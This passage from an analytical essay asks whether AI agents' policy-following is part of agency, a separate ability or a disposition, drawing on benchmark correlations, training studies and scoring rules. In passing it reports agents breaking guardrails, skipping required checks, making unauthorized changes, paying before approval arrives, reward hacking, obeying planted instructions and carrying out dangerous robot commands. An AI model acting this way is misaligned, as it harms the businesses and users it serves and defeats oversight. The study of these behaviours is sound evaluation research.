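Real comparisons tend to look like the first case. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was only slightly higher for two benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for two in different categories (0.68). The categories were math, coding, reasoning and other, so instruction following had none of its own. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5,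 released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common, and with so few models, unrelated scores give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such analyses mostly reflects model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, in a regular way that has no equivalent among people. Kearns built a statistical model in which size contributes to several capabilities, which in turn contribute to the scores. It fit results on a set of reasoning puzzles better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it had no dominant factor. The puzzles didn't test instruction following, but the same problem would affect any analysis that mixes large and small models. For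 instance, model size could partly explain the strong correlation across systems in ANCHOR between solving tasks and meeting constraints.

A real general ability wouldn't settle whether instruction following is a separate ability either. People who do well on verbal tests tend to do well on spatial tests, but psychologists still count verbal and spatial ability as separate. Verbal tests correlate with each other more than general ability predicts, and so do spatial tests. A brain injury can also damage one ability and largely spare the other. To show that instruction following is separate in the same way, researchers would need several instruction-following tests that correlate with each other more than general ability predicts, and an intervention that changes one ability without the other.

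### Deep and contingent general factors

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce the same dominant component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each separately. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers improve them all.

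In a deep world, a company that trains its model to repair software also gets better policy-following without training for it. In a contingent world, it has to train policy-following separately, or its customers may get an agent that repairs software very well but pays vendors nobody has checked. Jackson's remark that complex instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of progress in coding describes a contingent world.

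Epoch AI treats the second component it found in benchmark scores as weak evidence for the contingent world, in which abilities improve together because developers train for each of them. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though that spending would also make sense if such training generalized well. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't practiced and checking whether the scores still follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. IFBench came close to this test by using unfamiliar constraints, and leading models did much worse on them than on IFEval's.

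The contingent world differs slightly from the separate-ability view. In a fully contingent world, planning, tool use and error recovery would also be independent of one another, and agency would just be a name for a collection of skills, which could include instruction following as easily as any other.

### Looking for something beyond general ability

A better test adjusts for general ability first. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for four benchmarks of agent safety, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured general ability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on general ability, a safety score and an outside outcome. They then removed whatever general ability could predict from the safety and outcome rankings, and correlated what was left. The result is called a partial correlation.

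General ability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general ability, none of the safety scores was clearly related to task success. The partial correlation was 0.16 for InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an outsider has planted in its data. That test resembles the step in policy-following where an agent decides whose instructions to follow. Because the sample was small, Wang and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so this result does not rule out a real connection.

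One relationship did remain after controlling for general ability. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out, had a partial correlation of 0.72 with safety on a separate test of disguised harmful requests. The two tests measure similar conduct by different methods, and models that behaved well on one tended to behave well on the other. A distinct trait should produce this pattern, but the trait needn't be an ability. Refusing harmful requests depends a good deal on inclination, and when Wang and colleagues compared models of similar general ability, safety differed considerably between developers.

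The same method would work for instruction following. Let X be a model's score for following instructions, Y its success on long tasks that have no policy, and Z its general ability. The standard formula for a partial correlation is

r(XY·Z) = (r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)) / √((1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²))

Suppose that X and Y correlate at 0.86 and 0.83 with general ability, roughly the loadings of IFBench and Terminal-Bench. If X and Y correlate at 0.71 with each other, their partial correlation is about zero, and general ability explains the whole correlation. If they correlate at 0.80, their partial correlation is about 0.30. Whether X and Y share anything beyond general ability therefore depends on a small difference in how strongly they correlate.

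If instruction following is part of agency, scores on instruction-following tests and long-task tests should still correlate after controlling for general intelligence, because the two abilities would share more than that. If it is a separate ability, that correlation should be small, while two different tests of instruction following should still correlate with each other. Reliably detecting a partial correlation of 0.30 takes about 85 models, far more than most agent studies test. Researchers don't seem to have run this comparison yet.

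The audit by Wang and colleagues also shows that correlations can be unreliable when an audit covers few models. Among their first seven models, two of the safety scores appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

The choice of score matters too. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behavior in records of agents at work, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested on the main score. Scores that count only broken prohibitions have a similar weakness, because an agent can do well on them by doing nothing.

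### What agents learn before they can follow instructions

Training offers more direct evidence, because researchers can change one ability and observe the other. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model that follows instructions poorly. Further training teaches it to answer requests and use tools. If agency depended on following instructions from the start, a base model should show little agency.

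*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns successful runs by agents and people into questions that a base model can handle. A typical question gives the task and the first few steps of a run, and the model has to pick the best next step from a list or write the next command. Most questions come with three worked examples, so the model can copy the format without having to follow instructions about it. Base models' scores on these questions correlated closely with how well their fully trained versions repaired real software on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents.

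General tests predicted agentic performance much less well. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. So agentic skill varies a good deal among models that score alike on general knowledge, although comparing scores across many model generations hides this because one factor dominates them. Models of similar size also differed widely on APTBench, which Qin and colleagues attribute to how much of the training data was suited to agents. This is consistent with the link between general and agentic ability depending on training.

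This suggests that a model can learn much of how to plan before it can follow instructions, which gives some support to the view that the two are separate abilities. But choosing the next step from a list demands much less than completing a task. The later agent scores all come from versions that had since learned to follow instructions, and a base model that ignored every request would be useless as an agent, however well it planned.

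### What training on agent tasks does to instruction following

Knowing whether agentic training improves other agentic work helps in judging whether it improves policy-following. *AgentRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning on five agent environments and found that models trained on one did well there but poorly on the others. A model trained on all five nearly matched the best specialist on each.

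Broader training transfers more widely. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. Its scores rose by between 4.7 and 20.0 points on all six outside benchmarks, including in two harnesses not used in training. The benchmarks included software projects that take hours, much longer than any training task. But the improvements came from behaviors that the training tasks and reward favored, so there is little reason to expect better rule-following unless the reward favors that too.

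*AgentRL* also makes it harder to interpret cases where training doesn't transfer. If training on one agent task doesn't improve another, its failure to improve instruction following isn't by itself evidence that instruction following is a separate ability.

Some agentic training makes instruction following worse. According to Poolside, reinforcement learning tends to make a model forget the constraints in its system prompt unless the training rewards following them. More than half of the agentic tasks then earned no reward because the model had broken a constraint before anyone evaluated its code. Poolside responded by generating extra requirements for each coding task and adding them to the system prompt, so the model practiced following them while solving the task. This developer's account of its own training is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it closely matches Jackson's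 remark.

*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) describes a more specific kind of damage. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. After distillation in one domain, students wrote what looked like a request to the user and used a tool in the same turn, and some of those actions needed information or authorization that the user hadn't given. Agent A would be doing the same if it wrote to Ms Ortega for approval and paid the invoice without waiting for her answer. Adding training on customer-service tasks like those in the test reduced the problem, so the students evidently had to learn when to wait separately from learning to act.

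The separate-ability view easily explains both cases, but so do two other explanations. A neural network can lose an old skill when it learns a new one, even if the two are closely related. The training may also have changed the models' inclinations. Rewarding finished work teaches a model to finish, and a model that no longer follows a system prompt may still be able to. Retesting the models with reminders, as Gamage did for long conversations, would help distinguish these explanations.

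### Training across many harnesses

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tracked instruction following and other abilities under different training. They built 243 versions of a harness by varying five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the format of tool output, how past messages are handled and the required workflow. One group of models trained in a single version and another in a balanced selection of 18. Both groups then worked on the same 200 tasks in 18 versions that neither had seen.

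With the more effective of two training methods, training in many harnesses raised the smaller model's success on these tasks from 37.3% to 52.8%. A language model also read the complete records and rated six behaviors on a five-point scale. All six improved. The largest gains were in keeping track of the state of the work, complying with the workflow and recovering from errors, followed by instruction following and the use of unfamiliar tools. Reading the tools' output improved least.

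Bai and colleagues define instruction following as obeying the system instructions and the constraints set by the harness. Workflow compliance means carrying out required procedures, such as making a plan first or checking progress every three steps. Both are kinds of policy-following. When the researchers changed the training, workflow compliance improved along with two abilities that appear on most lists of agentic skills. This is probably the best available evidence from training for the view that policy-following is part of agency.

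The evidence has three weaknesses. The training harnesses included different system prompts and workflows, so the models practiced following varied instructions directly and didn't learn the skill from agentic work alone. A single judge gave all six ratings after reading the same record, and a judge who sees a run succeed may rate everything about it higher. Uneven gains across behaviors don't show separate abilities either, since some behaviors may have had more room to improve.

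Part of what looks like instruction following may also be familiarity with a harness, the interface through which a model performs a task. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) distinguishes competence with the interface from competence at the task itself. Training in one harness cut a model's score in another from 33.5 to 0.1. The model is unlikely to have forgotten how to do nearly everything the test required, so it had presumably lost the ability to work through the other interface. Training in several harnesses largely prevented the drop. A model that breaks a rule in an unfamiliar harness may similarly have misunderstood where the rule comes from or how to carry it out.

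### Training on instructions and testing on agent work

There is less evidence in the other direction. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) changed the instructions and not the model. Across 21,120 runs, coding agents solved more problems when given a standard plan for repairing software. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced departures from it and also raised success. Without a plan, agents fell back on routines from their training that were often incomplete. Following the plan more closely led to better results, but the plan was itself good advice about how to do the job, unlike a rule about telephoning new vendors.

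The CC-Gen experiments trained models on policies, but they measured success under those policies and on IFEval, not on agent work without rules. A clean experiment would start with four copies of one model. One copy would train only on following varied instructions in single replies, another only on long agent tasks with no policy, and a third on both, while the fourth would get the same amount of unrelated training. The experiment would then test all four on new policies, agent tasks without policies, and agent tasks under a policy.

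If instruction training alone improved scores on agent tasks without policies, that would be strong evidence for a shared ability. The two abilities would look separate if each kind of training improved only its own tests. Agent tasks with a policy would show whether a model trained on each skill separately can combine them or has to practice them together, the way Poolside's model did.

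## How benchmarks and indexes count instruction following

Even without such an experiment, benchmark designers must decide whether an agent loses points for breaking a rule, and how many. Their decision can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose a test has N tasks. Each task has objectives, such as paying an invoice, and prohibitions, such as not paying a vendor whom nobody has phoned. For task i, let cᵢ be the share of the objectives that the agent meets, and let vᵢ be 1 if the agent breaks any prohibition and 0 if it breaks none. Let sᵢ be the state of the company's records at the end of the run and gᵢ the state that an agent following the policy would have left. The expression [sᵢ = gᵢ] is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Evaluators can then score an agent in four main ways:

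| Scoring rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Result only | R = (1/N) Σ cᵢ |
| Result under the policy | P = (1/N) Σ [sᵢ = gᵢ] |
| Zero for any breach | Z = (1/N) Σ cᵢ(1 − vᵢ) |
| Two separate scores | R, and B = (1/N) Σ vᵢ |

Suppose Agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks with one objective per task. Agent A meets 80 objectives and breaks a prohibition in 30 tasks, while Agent B meets 60 objectives and breaks a prohibition in 5 tasks. If each agent breaks prohibitions at the same rate in the tasks it completes and the tasks it fails, scoring every task with a breach as zero gives Agent A 80 × 0.70 = 56 points and Agent B 60 × 0.95 = 57. Scoring the result under the policy counts only the breaches that leave a trace in the records. If half of them do, Agent A gets 80 × 0.85 = 68 points and Agent B gets 60 × 0.975 = 58.5.

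| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 80 | 60 | A |
| Result under the policy, half the breaches visible | 68 | 58.5 | A |
| Zero for any breach | 56 | 57 | B |
| Two separate scores | 80 met, 30 breaches | 60 met, 5 breaches | Neither |

Agent B's lead under zeroing is fragile. If Agent A had broken a prohibition in 28 tasks instead of 30, it would have scored 57.6 and ranked first. The scores also assume that breaches are spread evenly across completed and failed tasks. If Agent A broke rules in order to finish, all 30 breaches would fall on tasks it completed, and its score would drop to 50. If as many as possible fell on tasks it failed, it would score 70. Agent B's score could only range from 55 to 60.

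Combining results and breaches in one number requires deciding how much a breach counts against completed tasks. With the formula R − wB, where w is the number of completed tasks that one breach cancels out, the two agents tie at w = 0.8. A company that would give up more than 0.8 of a completed task to avoid one breach should hire Agent B. Companies will choose different values of w, because paying a fraudster does far more harm than breaking a rule about file names. Zeroing a task's credit after a breach also sets a weight, but that weight depends on how much credit the agent had earned on the task. A breach therefore lowers Agent A's score by 0.8 points on average and Agent B's by 0.6. No breach can lower the score by more than one task, even if it empties the company's account.

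### τ-bench and the chance of succeeding every time

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in 2024. In each task, an agent is given a written company policy, talks to a customer played by a language model, and uses tools to change a database. The test compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The correct database reflects the policy, so an agent that grants a forbidden refund fails the task. In the table, this is the rule that scores the result under the policy. It fits the part-of-agency view because it counts serving the customer and following the policy as a single achievement.

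The benchmark also popularized a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. For example, six successes in eight attempts give a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but pass^k is more relevant when a failed attempt can't be discarded, such as a company's payment to the wrong vendor.

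The two measures can differ widely. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while one that solves every task half the time has the same average success but a pass^8 of only 0.4%. When τ-bench appeared, agents built on leading models such as GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 in the retail setting was below 25%. Real agents usually fall between the two extremes. The agent that Zwerdling and colleagues tested without extra checks solved 45.0% of their airline tasks on a single attempt and 22.7% in all ten. With a 45% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% in all ten, so it must have handled some requests much more reliably than others.

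A company wants a high pass^k from an agent that works under a standing policy, but the measure isn't specific to policies. It penalizes occasional miscalculations as much as occasional failures to remember a rule. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses pass^5 for a test of data analysis with spreadsheets and the average success rate over all attempts for most of its other tests.

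Sierra's later versions also emphasize the result. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the agent and the simulated customer must work together, and the agent succeeds if, for instance, the customer's mobile data works at the end. In τ³-Banking, the agent must search a large, disorganized collection of documents for the information it needs. Grading by results still requires care. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of τ³-Banking in which Sierra had corrected errors in how runs were graded when they went wrong and then recovered.

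### Required checks that the final state doesn't record

Suppose Agent A pays a new vendor without arranging the telephone call, and the vendor is genuine. The payment records look exactly as they would if somebody had phoned. If 98 of every 100 new vendors are genuine, an agent that never arranges a call will still leave correct records for those 98. A test of the final state catches the agent only on the other two, and only if the test includes them.

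An agent can skip a check the policy requires and still reach the correct outcome because circumstances happened to be favorable. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a latent policy failure. *PolicyGuide* audits only runs that passed the benchmark and calculates the share of the agent's database changes that lacked an earlier lookup the policy required. For an ordinary agent, the share was 25.4% in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. PolicyGuard, which reviews each action before the agent takes it, brought no clear improvement, with 32.5% and 47.3%. Guiding the agent through the whole workflow reduced the shares to 15.6% and 34.7%. A program derived from the policy decides which lookups count as required, so mistakes in that program may account for some of these cases.

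*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found even more breaches by checking procedures in general. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedure. The model is now two years old, and the breaches vary in importance. In 11 instances, the agent did a calculation itself when the policy required a calculator tool, such as correctly adding $248 and $259. A skipped identity check would be far more serious, but each counts as one violation. A score for procedure therefore needs some judgment about which steps protect somebody.

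An agent can also reach the goal and do something else that nobody wanted. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and 12.8% of successful runs made changes that weren't on the list. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common in tasks whose steps depended on one another or involved several tools. A test of the final state can catch these changes only if it checks everything the agent could have changed.

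Checking every step has the opposite weakness. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in regulated businesses such as insurance, where a sequence of agents handles each request and every check can pass even though the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. The split €9,000 job is a simple example. To catch both Agent A's missing phone call and the split invoice, an evaluator has to inspect the steps as well as the result. Such a benchmark takes more work to build, because its designers must specify which steps are compulsory and which are just one way of doing the job.

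### AutomationBench and zero for a broken rule

Zapier, whose software connects business applications, built AutomationBench from patterns in its customers' workflows. An agent carries out a task across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* scores only the final state of these programs, with no language model as judge.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, on 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The tasks have nearly 12,000 programmed checks, about 18 each. Each check is either an objective, which the agent has to make true, or a guardrail, which is true at the start and must not be made false by the agent. The score for a task is the share of its objectives that the agent met, or zero if the agent broke any guardrail. This is the zeroing formula from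 the table.

Every model broke business rules when the leaderboard opened in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 48.6%, although it met 73% of the objectives, so about a third of its credit came from tasks in which it also broke a guardrail. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 42.6%. But Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest violations per task, 0.46 compared with 0.55 for Opus 4.8, and met 15.0 objectives per violation compared with 13.5. The same runs therefore put Opus 4.8 ahead on score and Gemini 3.5 Flash ahead on objectives met per violation.

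Scores have risen quickly since then. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%. Artificial Analysis also reported that Astra met every objective without breaking a guardrail on 41.6% of tasks, compared with 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page with 79.3%, and had met 94% of the objectives.

These figures allow a rough estimate of where the best models still lose points, assuming that Artificial Analysis averages objectives and scores in the same way. In July, Fable 5 lost 27 points to unmet objectives and 24 to broken guardrails. In November, Gemini 4 Neon lost 6 points to unmet objectives and 15 to broken guardrails. The leading agents can now do nearly all of the work in this test, and they lose most of the remaining points by breaking guardrails along the way.

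On the same page, two small, old Gemma 3 models and gpt-oss-20b have the fewest violations, at 0.00 per task. They probably did very little work, as gpt-oss-20b often did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. Zeroing doesn't reward this, because an idle agent meets no objectives.

### One index through 2026

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, which, according to VentureBeat, developers and corporate buyers watch closely. The organization has changed the index's tests of instruction following repeatedly:

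| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | IFBench joins the index |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | τ²-Bench Telecom joins |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Four categories with equal weight: Agents, Coding, General and Scientific Reasoning |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | IFBench leaves; τ³-Banking takes the place of τ²-Bench Telecom, with a weight of 14% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | The weight of τ³-Banking falls to 5% |
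| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA takes the place of τ³-Banking, also at 5% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | The Agents category becomes Knowledge Work; AutomationBench-AA keeps its 5% |

Version 4.0 of the index put IFBench in its General category and τ²-Bench Telecom in Agents, according to the website *LLM Benchmarks*. It thus treated following instructions about the form of an answer as a general skill and working for a customer under a policy as agency. This fits the view that instruction following is a separate ability for short instructions, and the view that it is part of agency for long policies. Since June, the index has had no separate test of instruction following, and following instructions better raises a model's score only if the model also gets work done.

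Artificial Analysis (2026) made this change for a practical reason, explaining that IFBench no longer distinguished the best models well enough. Five weeks earlier, however, Ai2 had published a post in which Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained why the test remained hard. In May, Grok 4.3 scored 81.3% on IFBench and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. A range of more than 20 points among strong models isn't saturation in the usual sense, though models released in the following weeks may have narrowed it.

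The May scores also show that IFBench reveals little about how well models follow long policies. Grok 4.3 was near the top of IFBench but passed fewer than 2% of its runs on HANDBOOK.md. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored more than 20 points lower on IFBench but passed 8–10% of its HANDBOOK.md runs. In July, Artificial Analysis observed that Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns on AutomationBench-AA, and thought this was consistent with the model declaring tasks complete too early. Grok 4.3 may therefore be good at following instructions in a single reply but poor at the sustained work that following a handbook requires. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but an index that used IFBench to represent policy-following would have ranked Grok 4.3 above Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reverse of their order on HANDBOOK.md.

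Even the test that remains has little influence on the index. It has a weight of 5%, so the difference between Agent A's 80 under result-only scoring and its 56 under zeroing changes the index by 1.2 points. In September, a difference of that size could have broken the tie between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, but it could not have moved Claude Opus 5, at 51, past them. Some of the other tests also give no credit after a single failure. In FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15%, a code change that fails any blocking check scores zero.

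In GDP.pdf, another of these tests, models answer questions about long professional documents, with no policy to follow and no actions to take. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. Each task has about 13 criteria, nearly the same number as in HANDBOOK.md. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.1 did better on HANDBOOK.md, with 47.1%. The criteria surely differ in difficulty, but the comparison supports the earlier point that a task with many parts can produce low strict scores even without a policy.

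Artificial Analysis's test labels don't commit it to any of the three views. *AI Model Evaluations* labels AutomationBench-AA and the τ benchmarks as both "Agentic" and "Instruction Following", but IFBench as only "Instruction Following". Terminal-Bench 4.0 also has both labels, although a run passes if the finished work passes the tests. Averaging the scores of every test labeled "Instruction Following" would mostly measure success at agentic work.

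### What each view implies for reporting

Someone who accepted one of the three views and followed it consistently would report results like this:

| Decision | Part of agency | Separate ability | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score for agents | Result under the policy, or zero for a breach | Result only, with a second score beside it | Result only |
| Where breaches appear | Inside the headline | In a capability score of their own | In a safety report |
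| Thresholds for dangerous capability | Combined score | Both scores | Best result under any conditions |
| Better rule-following counts as | Capability | A second kind of capability | Safety |

A combined headline score is convenient for a company that wants to hire a payment agent, because work done against the company's rules has little value to it. But different agents can get the same score, and it may hide a large change in behavior. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling agents to ask for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% for three models and lowered their goal scores by 13–17 points. Suppose the same instruction cuts Agent A's breach rate by 60%, from 30% to 12%, and its completed tasks from 80 to 65. Under zeroing, its score rises from 56 to 65 × 0.88 = 57.2. A buyer who saw only that score would think little had changed, although the agent now breaks far fewer rules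 and leaves many more tasks unfinished.

Two scores would reveal the change, but buyers would still have to decide how much a breach matters, and a developer could advertise whichever number is better. Ranking models would also still require a choice about how to use the two scores. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which tests how well models refuse dangerous requests, measures how much harmful content a model produces and how often it refuses harmless requests. The leaderboard ranks models by the first figure and puts the second in parentheses, so a model that refuses nearly everything can rank high.

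On the disposition view, the headline should contain only the result, and Agent A deserves its 80. Anyone who reads the headline and skips the safety report would hire the agent that breaks a rule in almost a third of its tasks. The view could also lead evaluators to treat mistakes as misconduct. The model that approved the $7,500 item in HANDBOOK.md had confused two accounts, and listing this in a safety report as a breach of the rules would point readers to the wrong remedy.

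### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies have made commitments that depend on what their models can do, such as pausing development if a system approaches a specified level of danger. Independent reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar complaint about promises to match safety measures to capability. Any remaining threshold still requires a score to determine whether a model has reached it.

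Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once an agent can complete 70% of a set of tasks that resemble a dangerous job. Agent A crosses that threshold with 80% under result-only scoring, but under zeroing it scores 56% and doesn't. A criminal using Agent A won't mind that it breaks a company's rules, though, and breaking rules may even be part of the job. A combined score would therefore let an agent seem less dangerous because it breaks more rules.

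People who see instruction following as part of agency can reply that the test measures obedience to the wrong person, and that an evaluator should grade the agent on a criminal's instructions to find out how useful it is to the criminal. This is a fair reply, but it means that the score that helps a company choose an agent can't also be used to trigger safeguards, even if policy-following is part of agency.

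The disposition view has the clearest implication for testing. Evaluators should measure the best result they can get from a model under any conditions, since inclinations can change with a prompt or further training. For example, anyone who had tested GPT-6 Astra's coding only on work framed as safety research would have underestimated the model. This approach requires a lot of extra testing, and evaluators never know whether they have found the best conditions.

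Breaches matter for a different decision, which is how much freedom to give an agent. Agent B could be the better choice for unsupervised work even though it is less capable on every measure of results. The threshold for that decision would use the breach rate B, with a minimum for R so that an agent can't qualify by doing nothing. On the separate-ability view, the developer would routinely set this second threshold. Its drawback is that B depends on the test's deadlines and temptations, so a low B from a test with few of them could lead the developer to give an agent too much freedom.

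### Whether progress counts as capability or as safety

Between July and late November 2026, the best score on AutomationBench-AA rose by about 31 points, from 48.6% (Fable 5) to 79.3% (Gemini 4 Neon). Gemini 4 Neon met more objectives and also lost less of its credit to broken guardrails, keeping about 84% of what it had earned, compared with about 67% for Fable 5. Breaking fewer guardrails accounts for between 13 and 17 of the 31 points, depending on which improvement is counted first. If objectives had stayed at 73%, it would have raised the score to about 62%, a gain of 13 points. If objectives had improved first, it would have added the last 17 points.

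Artificial Analysis counts all 31 points as progress in intelligence. Its separate Safety Index, announced on December 1, measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. The tracker lists reward hacking as a hazard, alongside manipulation and the hijacking of agents by hidden instructions. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that edits a record it was told to leave alone could thus score worse on an intelligence index or a safety tracker, depending on which test detected the edit.

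Counting fewer rule breaches as a safety gain lets a company present an ordinary product improvement as safety work, because an agent that reads a policy more carefully breaks fewer rules and is also easier to sell. Wang and colleagues adjusted safety scores for general ability in their audit partly for this reason. If fewer breaches count as capability instead, a team that halves an agent's breaches without raising the number of completed tasks may get little credit. A developer could also report the same improvement as both safety and capability, and readers who add the two together would count it twice.

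### When the instructions are harmful

An agent that carefully follows a bank's policy could also follow a fraudster's instructions. Those instructions may also have conditions, exceptions and prohibitions, and an agent that loses track of them would be less useful to the fraudster.

In RoboHarm, a robot test reported by Digital Trends, three AI models controlled the same pair of robot arms. Each model received five dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, 20 times apiece. Ai2's MolmoAct2 completed 6 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 and GPT-6 Astra completed 60. MolmoAct2 never refused and cannot refuse in words, so its low figure reflects a lack of skill. Fable 5.1 refused 20 attempts on safety grounds and Astra refused 2. Excluding refusals, Fable 5.1 completed 43% of its attempts and Astra 61%. The test used only five scenes and one wording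 for each instruction, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings.

Astra would rank first on RoboHarm whether the score measured only results or instruction following. This is consistent with the part-of-agency and separate-ability views, because an ability can serve good or bad ends. On those views, though, a developer who trains agents to follow instructions better can't simply call the resulting agents safer. The disposition view is harder to reconcile with RoboHarm, because refusing a harmful instruction and breaking a legitimate rule are both failures to do as told, yet only the second is a fault. Its defenders have to specify whose instructions a well-disposed agent should follow.

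None of the four scoring formulas distinguishes a company's policy from a fraudster's instructions. An evaluator who wants to credit agents only for following legitimate instructions needs a second set of tasks with harmful instructions, where completing the task lowers the score. MolmoAct2 would do well on such a set because it would fail the tasks, which is also why gpt-oss-20b has no violations on AutomationBench-AA. The evaluator would therefore also have to record whether the agent refused or merely failed.
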